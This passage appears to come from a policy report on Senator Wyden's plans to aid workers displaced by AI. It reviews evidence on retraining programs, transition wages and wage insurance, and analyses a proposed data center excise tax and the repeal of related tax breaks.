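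Wyden could keep the principle of compensation without requiring proof that AI caused a worker's job loss. The companies that profit from AI could pay the tax, and anyone who had to change occupations could use the money to retrain. Some of the money would go to people AI never harmed, but the customer service agent could start the nursing course without waiting for an investigation of the call center.

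## Evidence on paying workers while they retrain

Transition wages would give the customer service agent time to train as a nurse. The training is worthwhile only if nursing turns out better than the job the agent would have found without it, by enough to make up for a year of lost earnings. Many past retraining programs struggled to meet this standard. The most successful ones prepared people for jobs that local employers were already trying to fill.

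### Trade Adjustment Assistance after four years and after ten

The national evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance had discouraging results. Researchers couldn't assign people to the program at random because the law entitled every certified worker to help. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants in 26 states with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who lost jobs in 2005 and 2006 but weren't eligible. Researchers surveyed 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers about four years after the layoffs.

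The program got more people into training. About 66 percent of participants took some training, compared with 27 percent of comparison workers, and 51 percent earned a credential, compared with 21 percent. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than comparison workers. They worked almost as many weeks (33 against 35), so lower pay probably explains much of the difference. Younger participants had roughly caught up by the middle of the third year, but older ones never did. Even with the weekly payments, participants had less total income than comparison workers.

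Benjamin Hyman, who later worked on California's tracker of AI job losses, reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). His study used the fact that the Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators largely according to who had time, and that some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Groups of workers from similar plants could therefore get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their job prospects.

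Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions the investigator had approved. A group whose investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient was about 6 points more likely to win approval. The effect of the program is then the difference in later earnings between workers with lenient and strict investigators, divided by the difference in their approval rates. Suppose workers with lenient investigators are 30 points more likely to be approved, and that they later earn an average of $1,500 more a year. If leniency affects earnings only through approval, approval raises earnings by an average of $5,000 a year for workers whose approval depended on the investigator's leniency.

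The calculation used Census earnings records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

The annual gain shrank to zero by the tenth year, but it didn't fade in states where participants trained for longer than the median. Hyman suspects that many short vocational courses taught skills that soon became obsolete. That is plausible, though states with longer courses may also have had better colleges.

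### Why the two studies disagree

The length of the follow-up can't be the main explanation. The gains in Hyman's data were largest soon after training ended, so a four-year study should have picked up some of them.

The recession matters more, because people who lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 and trained for a year or two returned to the job market as it was collapsing, while most of the comparison workers had returned earlier. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011 and include many years that were better for finishing a course.

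The choice of comparison group also matters. Someone who finds a good job within a month has no reason to enroll in a long program, so participants tend to have worse prospects. Matching on age, education and past pay can't fully correct for this. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, they found that the program raised employment in the final quarter, and they no longer found that it reduced earnings. They regard that result as an upper bound on the program's effect. Hyman's study largely avoids this problem because workers couldn't choose their investigator.

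His method is better for measuring the program's effect, but his result applies to borderline petitions, where a different investigator might have decided the other way. He also left out workers who had earned more than $50,000 a year, and his sample is mostly rural, stand-alone factories. A programmer or an accountant displaced by AI might gain much less.

Even on Hyman's figures, the program was only a fair investment for the country. He estimated an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, depending on the assumed economic damage from taxes. The return to the workers was close to 50 percent because taxpayers covered most of the cost. The extra taxes the workers later paid did not cover the government's spending.

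### A randomized trial of federal job training

Trade Adjustment Assistance combined income support with training, so it is hard to tell which one helped. The Labor Department's main programs for low-income adults and displaced workers pay for courses and sometimes for books, travel or child care, but generally not for living expenses. A randomized trial has tested these programs.

From November 2011 to April 2013, job centers in 28 randomly selected areas assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups, as described in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). The first group could use the centers' basic services, get one-on-one help from staff and apply for training money. The second could get the basic services and staff help, and the third only the basic services. These limits lasted 15 months. The researchers surveyed people after 15 and 30 months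 and followed their earnings in a national employment database for 36 months, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

In an interim report, McConnell, Fortson and colleagues (2016) found that one-on-one help had raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17 percent, after 15 months. The final results at 30 months also showed higher earnings, according to Mathematica. By contrast, in their research review *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) conclude that recent evaluations suggest the programs' retraining did not improve outcomes.

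The courses may still have been useful. The trial tested an offer of training money, which some people in the first group never used, while people in the other groups could pay for courses with Pell Grants or their own savings, so the difference between the groups is smaller than the effect of a course on someone who takes it. Thirty months is also a short time to recover the cost of a year in class. But a few meetings with an adviser cost far less than a year of tuition and income support, and they produced a measurable gain within the same period.

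### Programs built around employers' vacancies

In sector programs, a training provider picks an industry with unfilled jobs that pay reasonably well, asks companies what skills they need, and teaches those skills. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, and that the gains lasted.

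One of these trials, WorkAdvance, randomly assigned 2,564 people at four providers in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio between 2011 and 2013 and followed them for five years (Schaberg and Greenberg 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). The three-year results showed that the effects could last beyond two years and, in some cases, grow. Hyman found the opposite pattern for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

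The gains came mainly from participants moving into higher-paying industries and occupations, not just from more people working. In an earlier version of their paper, Katz and colleagues give two likely reasons. The programs taught skills that other employers would recognize, which companies hesitate to teach because a rival can hire the worker away. The programs also helped people without the usual background get into industries that rarely hired them.

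These results may not hold for people displaced by AI. Sector programs screen applicants and turn away those who seem unlikely to finish. The trials assigned people at random only after this screening, so they provide good evidence of gains for those admitted but little evidence about everyone else. The participants also started with low pay. Moving from $400 a week to $500 is a 25 percent gain, but a bookkeeper who used to earn $1,000 a week would lose half their pay by taking the same job. Training also doesn't create more jobs, so if a local hospital needs 50 technicians and 500 people train, it won't have jobs for the other 450.

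### Which programs worked

Income support isn't what separates the successful programs from the others.

| Program | Who chose the occupation | Weekly income during training | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | The worker, with state approval | Yes, often for two years | $3,300 lower in year four, or $50,000 higher over ten years |
| Federal programs for adults and displaced workers | The worker, from approved courses | Usually none from the program | Gains from one-on-one help, no clear gain from training money |
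| Sector programs | The provider, together with employers | Varied | 12 to 34 percent higher |

The sector programs involved employers from the start, led to credentials that other companies accepted, and helped participants with problems outside the classroom. Few federal courses did all three. According to Hyman, less than 1 percent of participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance trained on the job or as apprentices.

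None of these studies isolates the effect of paying people while they study. In the national evaluation, which comes closest, participants who received income without training lost more, relative to their comparison group, than those who trained. People chose whether to train, so this is only suggestive, but it supports Wyden's decision to make the payments conditional on education or retraining. Income support could still be essential for a single parent who would otherwise have to drop out, though its value would depend on the quality of the course.

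Congress could test whether longer payments help by randomly offering some recipients 26 weeks of transition wages and others 52. If the longer payments led more people to finish courses and find better jobs, there would be a good case for offering 52 weeks to everyone.

### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

Newer research looks directly at workers whose jobs AI could change. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024 to compare people who had taken federally funded training with similar people who had only received help looking for work. Before 2020, trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022 to 2024, the gain was $3,000 a quarter.

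Most of the increase came from people moving into work less exposed to AI, rather than from courses that taught them to work with it. In an earlier version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could retrain for AI-intensive jobs. But AI-exposed workers who aimed for such jobs gained about 29 percent less than those who learned more general skills.

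These numbers are encouraging, and they cover relevant workers. The most common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). But the gains may not hold up in late 2026, when employers are hiring very little. In 2022, employers were desperate for staff and took people they would normally have rejected. People who sign up for a course may also be more determined than people who don't, and matching can't account for that.

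Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic. They examined 23 million completed periods of participation in federal workforce programs from 2017 to 2023 and found that only about 5 percent involved any training. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45 percent of participants returned to their previous industry and 27 percent to their previous occupation.

About three quarters of those who did train earned more afterwards. But trainees had earned roughly half as much as other participants before they enrolled, and many people sign up just after an unusually bad period, so some trainees' earnings would have recovered anyway. The analysis also leaves out people who were still unemployed after the program, which makes the results look better than they were.

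The two studies are compatible, because training may have helped the few people who received it, while most participants got a little job-search help and returned to similar work. Jacobs and Canedy also used a different measure: whether people moved out of routine work, which older software and machinery tend to replace. A packer who becomes an office clerk might count as a success by that measure but be more exposed to AI than before.

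Many people in jobs exposed to AI may not need retraining. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated occupations by how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million had high exposure and little ability to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative work. If money is short, Congress could help this group first. A displaced software engineer with savings and many possible employers needs a paid year of study less than a 58-year-old office clerk does, although the clerk has fewer working years left to benefit from it.

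### Wage insurance

That clerk might do better with wage insurance, which tops up a displaced worker's pay if their new job pays less than the old one. It starts when unemployment benefits stop. President Obama proposed adding it to the national safety net in his fiscal 2017 budget, according to NELP's *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?*, but Congress didn't agree.

Trade Adjustment Assistance already included a small version of wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. Under the 2002 rules, it paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000.

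Suppose the bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week is 52 and is offered a job at $700 a week. Title I would pay $750 a week in unemployment benefits, so the job alone would at first bring in less than staying unemployed. Wage insurance would add $150 a week, for a total of $850, until it reached its $10,000 limit after about 67 weeks. By comparison, 26 weeks of transition wages at $750 would cost $19,500, before any tuition.

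*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used Census records to compare displaced workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with slightly younger ones. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. In a summary of the research, Hyman and colleagues explain that the program also saved the government money because workers drew fewer benefits and paid taxes on their higher earnings.

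Wage insurance has better evidence behind it than most retraining programs. But that evidence comes from people close to 50 who had lost jobs to trade, and a 30-year-old might lose more by taking the first available job instead of learning a new occupation. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who can't find a job, or graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

Wage insurance could also weaken workers' bargaining position. If the government covers half of any pay cut, an employer may be able to offer less. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, notes that such problems are easy to list and that many countries require severance pay instead. Severance pay set in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the worker's next wage. However, it pays the same to someone who finds an equally good job in a week as to someone whose income never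 recovers.

Wage insurance and transition wages suit different people, and Congress could let workers choose between them. The bookkeeper could take the $700 job with a supplement, and the customer service agent could train as a nurse on transition wages. Both could keep their regular benefits while deciding.

### Is 26 weeks enough?

If transition wages last 26 weeks and follow 26 weeks of regular benefits, a person who starts a course in week 9 after a layoff has income for the first 44 weeks of it. The table shows how much training that would cover.

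| Training | Approximate length | Weeks without income |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | 4 to 8 weeks | 0 |
| Computer support, in a WorkAdvance program in New York | 15 weeks | 0 |
| Practical nursing | 48 weeks | 4 |
| Average for trainees in Trade Adjustment Assistance | 54 weeks | 10 |
| Two-year college degree | 92 weeks | 48 |

Twenty-six weeks is enough for some of the courses that have raised earnings, if people enroll quickly. The computer support course, for example, is short and had strong results. But other successful programs take longer. Year Up, which trains young adults for office and technology jobs, combines about six months of classes with a six-month internship. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through community college courses, mostly in health care, that often last more than a year.

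A 26-week limit favors short courses, which Hyman suspects produce temporary gains. Congress could instead pay students until the end of an approved course, for up to two years, and require them to show progress. That would cost more per person and waste money on weak courses, so the longer the payments last, the more carefully states would have to choose which courses to approve.

### Choosing an occupation that will still be hiring

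Nobody can reliably predict which occupations will be hiring in ten years, and past programs have guessed badly. The most common occupations people trained for under Trade Adjustment Assistance from 2001 to 2007 included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Software has since taken over much of that work. They also included medical assistant and nursing aide, jobs that have held up much better but don't pay well.

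Avoiding an occupation because it might be automated can also be a mistake. In a 2016 forecast that Hyman cited, White House economists expected 1.3 million truck drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles by 2026. Most trucks still have drivers. Among the federal trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's data who found work, 16 percent drove trucks, the most common occupation. Someone who avoided trucking because of the forecast could have missed ten years of wages, but a 30-year-old who trains for it now is taking a larger risk than one who did so in 2016.

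Workers get little help with these decisions. Jacobs and Canedy cite earlier research that found more than 75,000 eligible programs but no comparable data on how well their graduates did. General advice about AI isn't much use either. A Miami Herald column quotes a consulting firm's recommendation of "AI fluency" and "uniquely human capabilities", and calls the second "a list of desirable traits, not a transition plan".

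It is easier to find out who is hiring now. Sector programs ask employers, and an apprentice already has an employer when training begins. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices had the highest success rate, though employers select them. Only about 2 percent of federally funded training in 2023–24 involved apprenticeships. Wyden could favor courses whose local employers agree to interview graduates, but few companies would make that promise in a recession, when the most people would need it.

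States could also publish how many graduates of each course find work in the field and what they earn. In the national evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, only 37 percent of people who trained for an occupation were working in it at the end. The share was more than half for nurses and other health care practitioners and about a third for office and administrative support. Judging by these figures, the customer service agent would do better to take the nursing course than a shorter course in office administration, even if the last four weeks are unpaid.

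## Taxes on data centers to pay for worker aid

Wyden wants the companies that operate data centers to help pay for retraining. His data center tax draft would create a new excise tax and end several tax breaks for building data centers. The excise tax could raise money for as long as data centers have customers. Ending bonus depreciation, the best-known of the tax breaks, would mostly make companies pay the same tax sooner.

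### From the white paper to the October draft

Wyden first published the plan on August 6, 2026, in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. The staff wrote that US data center construction had quadrupled in four years. They expected hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data center networks, to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. The staff argued that companies building at that pace don't need tax incentives and should help pay for the higher energy prices and job losses that may follow.

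The plan was milder than some others. In *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, Becker (2026) contrasted it with the nationwide halt to new data center construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed. Wyden's staff promised draft text in the fall, and Wyden released it on October 23.

| Subject | White paper, August 6 | Committee announcement, October 23 |
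|---|---|---|
| Excise tax | On operators' gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate" | On operators, with no rate given |
| Bonus depreciation | End it for new data centers | End it |
| Opportunity Zone benefits | End them for new data centers | End them |
| Real estate investment trusts | Exclude rents from new data centers | Not mentioned |
| Research credits | Not mentioned | End them |
| Use of the excise money | Open to comment, with priority for people harmed by AI | Worker assistance |

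The Senate Finance Committee used the words "such as" before its October list of tax breaks, so the draft could still include the change to real estate trusts.

The announcement doesn't give the excise tax's rate, size thresholds or start date. The details below come from the white paper, and Wyden may have changed some of them in the draft.

### How the excise tax would work

The tax would apply to a data center operator's gross receipts, or everything customers pay before the operator subtracts costs. The operator is the company that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services. This is often the owner, but if a property company leases a building to a cloud provider that runs it, the cloud provider would owe the tax.

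The staff defined a data center as a facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The facility doesn't have to be used for AI, so a company that stores hospital records or streams films could also owe the tax.

The tax would exempt internet infrastructure. It would also exempt a small data center that a company owns for its own staff, unless the company sells AI, cloud computing or similar services. Small local operators would be exempt if they don't sell to a hyperscaler. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson complained in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the staff hadn't defined "internet infrastructure" or "small". Companies would argue over both terms.

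No rate has been published, so nobody can calculate exactly how much a data center would owe. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Michel (2026) assumed a 3 percent rate and applied it to a model data center from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment. The data center costs $1 billion to build and takes in $220 million a year, so its operator would owe $6.6 million a year.

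Older equipment would reduce that amount. The staff regard late 2023 as the start of the current boom, and most operators wouldn't pay tax on the share of their assets put into use before 2024. If a fifth of the model data center's assets were that old, measured by original cost, its bill would fall to about $5.3 million. The largest companies wouldn't get the full exemption, and for everyone else it would shrink as they replaced old servers.

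Wyden's exemption for older assets is fair to companies that invested before anyone proposed the tax. But it would give up the revenue that does the least damage to investment, because taxing existing data centers, unlike taxing new ones, can't discourage companies from building them.

### When a company is its own customer

A hyperscaler that runs its own AI service in its own data center doesn't bill itself, so a tax on receipts could miss much of the industry. To prevent this, the staff proposed a minimum figure for receipts that would include part of the cost of the data center's buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a markup for profit. The company would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

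Suppose the rules counted $150 million of the model data center's construction cost each year, plus $50 million in expenses, and added a 20 percent markup. The minimum would be $240 million. At 3 percent, the company would owe $7.2 million even if its accounts showed no sales.

The minimum would apply to any operator whose data center assets originally cost more than a set amount, for example $25 billion. It would also apply to a facility if one customer uses more than half of it and spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. An AI developer that rents most of its computing power from a smaller company could therefore bring that company's data center under the rule. So could a large company that guarantees the smaller company's loans and effectively controls the facility.

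A minimum like this is probably necessary, but it makes the tax harsher in a slump. If demand for AI fell and the model data center took in only $100 million, a large operator would owe $7.2 million under the minimum instead of $3 million. The staff considered a limited credit for companies that pay on the minimum in one year and on actual receipts in the next. The credit would help after one bad year but not after several in a row.

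### Whether the money would reach workers

In its October headline, the committee described the excise tax as a way "to Fund Worker Assistance". Federal tax revenue normally goes into the Treasury's general fund, and Congress can spend it on anything. To reserve revenue for one purpose, Congress must pass a law that sends it to a particular account, as it does with the gasoline tax and the Highway Trust Fund. The committee's announcement doesn't mention a trust fund or any similar rule for the data center tax.

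The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, is an example of such a rule. It would tax data centers' electricity and assign the money to named trust funds. A trust fund does not guarantee more aid for workers, because Congress can cut other spending on the same purpose or change the law later. But workers could at least see how much the tax had raised for them.

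Neither the white paper nor the October announcement includes a revenue estimate, but the model data center allows a rough one. It takes in 22 cents a year for each dollar it cost to build. If the $700 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026 generated receipts at the same rate, they would total about $154 billion a year, and a 3 percent tax would raise about $4.6 billion. A second year of construction at that pace would add about the same amount.

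The estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Some of the spending is outside the United States, and data centers with expensive AI chips may need to earn more per dollar than in the model because the chips lose value quickly. Companies could also normally deduct the excise tax from their taxable profits, which would reduce their income tax payments and cancel about a fifth of the gain.

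On these numbers, the tax could pay for transition wages, which might cost $4.2 billion a year, but not also for the jobseeker allowance, which could cost roughly $33 billion. State payroll taxes would still pay for the higher regular benefits.

If AI spreads and displaces more people, data centers should take in more money, so the tax would raise more when workers needed more help. In an ordinary recession, however, the tax could raise less as more people lost their jobs, because companies might cut their spending on computing.

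### Bonus depreciation

A company that buys equipment can deduct the cost from its taxable profits, normally over several years as the equipment wears out. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct the full cost in the first year. A 2025 tax law made that full deduction permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*. The rule covers many kinds of equipment besides servers, but generally not a data center's building.

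The table compares the two methods for a company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21 percent. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, the company deducts 20 percent of the cost in the first year and 32 percent in the second. The deductions run into a sixth year because the servers count as bought halfway through the first year.

| Year | Tax saved by deducting at once | Tax saved under the five-year schedule | Lead of the immediate deduction so far |
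|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210.0 million | $42.0 million | $168.0 million |
| 2 | $0 | $67.2 million | $100.8 million |
| 3 | $0 | $40.3 million | $60.5 million |
| 4 | $0 | $24.2 million | $36.3 million |
| 5 | $0 | $24.2 million | $12.1 million |
| 6 | $0 | $12.1 million | $0 |

Both methods eventually save the company $210 million, but without bonus depreciation it loses the use of the money in the meantime. If the company could earn 7 percent a year on that money, the delay would cost it about $23 million in today's terms, or about a seventh of the $168 million difference in the first year.

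The government's gain also fades. If the company bought $1 billion of servers every year, ending bonus depreciation would raise $168 million in the first year. In the second year the company would owe another $168 million on its new servers, but deductions for the old ones would cut its tax by $67.2 million, leaving a gain of $100.8 million. By the sixth year the gain would be zero, so the extra revenue would continue only if purchases kept growing.

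Lautz and colleagues found this pattern when they estimated the effect of a similar bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. The bill would end bonus depreciation for data centers that devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI, unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. It would raise an estimated $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with about $26 billion of that coming in the first four years. From 2034 on, it would reduce revenue. The total could range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending mostly on how many data centers the bill covered.

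Wyden's version, as described in the white paper, has no AI threshold or environmental exception, so it would probably raise more money, with the same decline over time. That decline makes it a poor way to pay for a permanent benefit. It would work better for one-time costs, such as replacing the states' old computer systems.

Supporters of ending the break can point to how little tax the largest technology companies pay. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, compared with the official rate of 21 percent. These four companies and the chipmaker Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of that is only postponed tax, but a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing it by replacing old deductions with larger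 new ones.

### The other tax breaks

Ending the other breaks would raise less money at first, but more of it would be permanent.

Opportunity Zones are low-income areas where Congress encourages investment. An investor who has made a profit on an asset such as shares can put it into a fund that invests in a zone and delay the tax on that profit. If the investor keeps the new investment for at least ten years, any growth in its value is tax-free. Suppose someone puts $10 million into a data center this way and sells the stake ten years later for $25 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, the investor saves about $3.6 million in tax on the growth.

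Wyden objects that a data center provides few long-term jobs for the people who live near it. His case against this tax break is stronger than his case against the others, because the program is meant to help those people. A zone could still benefit from a data center's property taxes, unless the local government had waived them to attract the project.

The research credit reduces a company's tax bill directly, instead of reducing its taxable profits. Under the simpler of two formulas, the credit is 14 percent of the research spending that exceeds half the company's recent average. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year on research gets about $7 million.

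How much this change matters depends on what counts as a data center's research, which the committee's short description leaves unclear. Ending the credit only for research on cooling or server design would matter to few companies. But the credit can also cover the cost of renting computers for research, which might include some of the computing that AI developers buy to train new models. Ending the credit for rented computing too would raise taxes on AI research.

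The August plan also covered real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay almost no corporate tax if they distribute nearly all their income to shareholders. Some own data centers and rent them to technology companies. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), from the real estate industry's lobbying group, objected that the plan would effectively keep investors from using these trusts to fund new data centers. It also objected that companies would have to deduct the cost of data center equipment more slowly than that of equipment used elsewhere.

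### Who would bear the tax

The staff expected hyperscalers to bear most of the excise tax because they are building the most. But a company that pays a tax can often pass the cost on to customers through higher prices or to suppliers through lower payments.

At first, the owners would probably bear most of the tax. They can't quickly add or remove data centers, and they presumably already charge as much as customers will pay. If the tax led companies to build fewer data centers, computing power would become scarcer and its price would rise. An operator would need to raise prices by about 3.1 percent to recover a 3 percent tax in full. Eventually, much of the cost could fall on the businesses and consumers who use online services, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

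The burden would also vary with profits. The table shows what a 3 percent tax would take from the model data center if it couldn't raise prices.

| Profit margin | Yearly profit before the tax | Share of profit taken by the $6.6 million tax |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $88.0 million | 7.5% |
| 15% | $33.0 million | 20% |
| 10% | $22.0 million | 30% |
| 3% | $6.6 million | 100% |

Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this defeats Wyden's purpose. If the largest companies are also the most profitable, a tax on receipts takes a smaller share of their profits than of their weaker competitors'. His arithmetic is right, and the exemption for small local operators helps only partly, because it doesn't cover mid-sized companies that borrow heavily to build data centers and rent them to the largest companies.

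Michel's headline figure of more than 100 percent should be treated with more caution, because it depends on the data center's location and assumed profit margin. In the Tax Foundation's model, the data center already pays 80 percent of its profits in federal, state and local taxes in Santa Clara County, California, and the new tax would raise that to 100 percent. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise only from 24 to 44 percent. Michel also adds the full $6.6 million excise tax, although a company that deducted it from its taxable profits would lose only about $5.2 million. He gets above 100 percent by assuming a 10 percent profit margin, and even then only in four of the model's 12 places.

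Wyden could reduce the problem by taxing unusually high profits instead of receipts, but profits are easier to hide because a company can move them to a subsidiary in another country. Lautz and colleagues argue that ordinary taxes on corporate profits and capital gains will capture the returns from AI anyway. Their argument is less convincing because the most profitable companies don't pay close to the official rate.

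### Moves abroad and construction jobs

Lautz and colleagues warn that both Wyden's and Warner's proposals could push data centers overseas, because neither covers facilities outside the country. Wyden's staff left the question open in August and wanted to study how much the US lead in data centers and non-tax obstacles to moving would keep companies from leaving.

Companies already accept much higher taxes to be in the location they want. They operate data centers in both Santa Clara County and Charlotte, though in the Tax Foundation's model the same data center pays about $18.5 million more a year in tax in Santa Clara County. That difference is nearly three times Wyden's tax at 3 percent. Some AI work is easier to move than other kinds. A company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity and chips, while a bank may want its customer data kept in the United States and processed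 without delay.

Congress could also tax American customers' payments to foreign data centers. The white paper already proposes a similar rule for data centers in space. Their operators would owe the excise tax on services to US customers, and if an operator claimed that its satellites were foreign property, the American customer would have to withhold tax from the payment. Applying the same rule to data centers in Canada or the United Arab Emirates would make the tax harder to avoid, but it could provoke those countries to tax American cloud companies in return.

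The tax changes would probably eliminate some construction jobs. Over ten years, the excise tax on the model data center would have a present value of about $37 million after the income tax deduction. Slower depreciation would add as much as $23 million. Together they would raise the cost of the $1 billion project by about 6 percent. If construction fell by the same percentage, about 19,000 of the 319,000 extra construction jobs that Goldman Sachs links to data centers would disappear. Some of those electricians and builders would find other work, since Wyden's staff say that data centers are drawing skilled labor away from factories and redevelopment projects.

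Michel warns that the tax could end new data center development. A 6 percent increase in costs is unlikely to do that while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though it could stop projects that would barely have made a profit. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, gave a similar warning about a state tax plan in March, saying that it would "effectively halt investment" in Virginia, according to Fortune (2026). Virginia's lawmakers instead kept their sales tax exemption for data center equipment and taxed data centers' electricity, as TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, so the coalition's prediction was not tested.

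Some critics of the tax also oppose the tax breaks. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, predicted that companies would build data centers without subsidies and recommended ending all such subsidies, Thomson Reuters reported. This is consistent with Michel's view, because a company that doesn't need special help can still object to a special tax. Bonus depreciation is harder to classify as special help because it is available to most businesses. Wyden considers it an unnecessary incentive when data centers use it, while the Tax Foundation considers it the normal way to treat investment and sees taking it from one industry as a penalty.

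### Taxing data centers for jobs lost elsewhere

Data centers are convenient to tax because they are large, stay in one place and use electricity that can be metered, and because a few companies own many of the biggest. But it is the employer, rather than the data center's owner, that lays off a customer service agent after buying software that may run in a data center hundreds of miles away.

In the example of the call center that needed 64 agents instead of 80 because of new software, the other 16 would have cost about $666,000 a year at $800 a week each. If the company pays $400,000 a year for the software and a quarter of that goes to a data center operator, a 3 percent tax would add only about $3,100 a year even if the operator passed on all of it, so the company would still replace the agents.

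The excise tax therefore wouldn't do much to prevent layoffs. It would also charge a streaming service whose computers never replaced any workers. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel criticize this kind of mismatch in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, writing that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. They expect a tax specifically on AI to do far less than its supporters hope, and would rather change how the government taxes capital income in general.

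Ramzanali lists several taxes that would fall on employers instead, including a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. These would be tied more closely to job losses, but a charge only for AI layoffs would require proof that AI caused them, which is also a problem for transition wages. A charge for all layoffs would avoid that problem. State unemployment taxes already work partly this way, because employers pay more when their former workers draw benefits.

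Wyden's argument is stronger if the tax is meant to share the gains from AI rather than to punish or prevent layoffs. The companies that sell computing power profit when other businesses automate, wherever the layoffs take place. To share those gains, the tax only has to collect more from the companies that gain most, which a tax on receipts does imperfectly. It doesn't have to trace each lost job to a particular data center.

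### Electricity costs and public land

Most federal action on data centers concerns electricity bills, not jobs. Legislation such as the Ratepayer Protection Act addresses the fear that households will pay for the power plants and transmission lines that data centers need. Both parties face voter anger over this, according to *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026).

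In February, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill to guarantee that data centers wouldn't raise consumers' electricity rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). In September, Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico blocked a House-passed bill on energy costs, saying it didn't go far enough, and offered an alternative, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Harder (2026) reported in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* that by October, lawmakers were considering new charges and restrictions for data centers along with faster approval of energy projects.

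These bills would protect a data center's neighbors from higher electricity bills by making it pay for its own power line, but unlike Wyden's tax, they would raise no money for laid-off workers. Congress could do both, though the costs would add up for operators. Higher electricity costs would also slightly increase the excise tax for companies that pay the minimum, because the minimum is calculated partly from their spending on power.

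Salinas's bill would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to Thomson Reuters. A 100-megawatt facility running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. The tax would reward efficiency and be much simpler to collect than Wyden's, since an electricity meter gives the same reading whether a company sells its computing power or uses it itself. But Salinas expects it to raise only $1.76 billion a year, and her bill would spend the money on things like public lands, affordable housing and infrastructure, not on displaced workers. In comments on the white paper, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) urged Wyden's staff to consider taxing energy use as well as receipts, and to use part of the money to lower bills for low- and moderate-income households.

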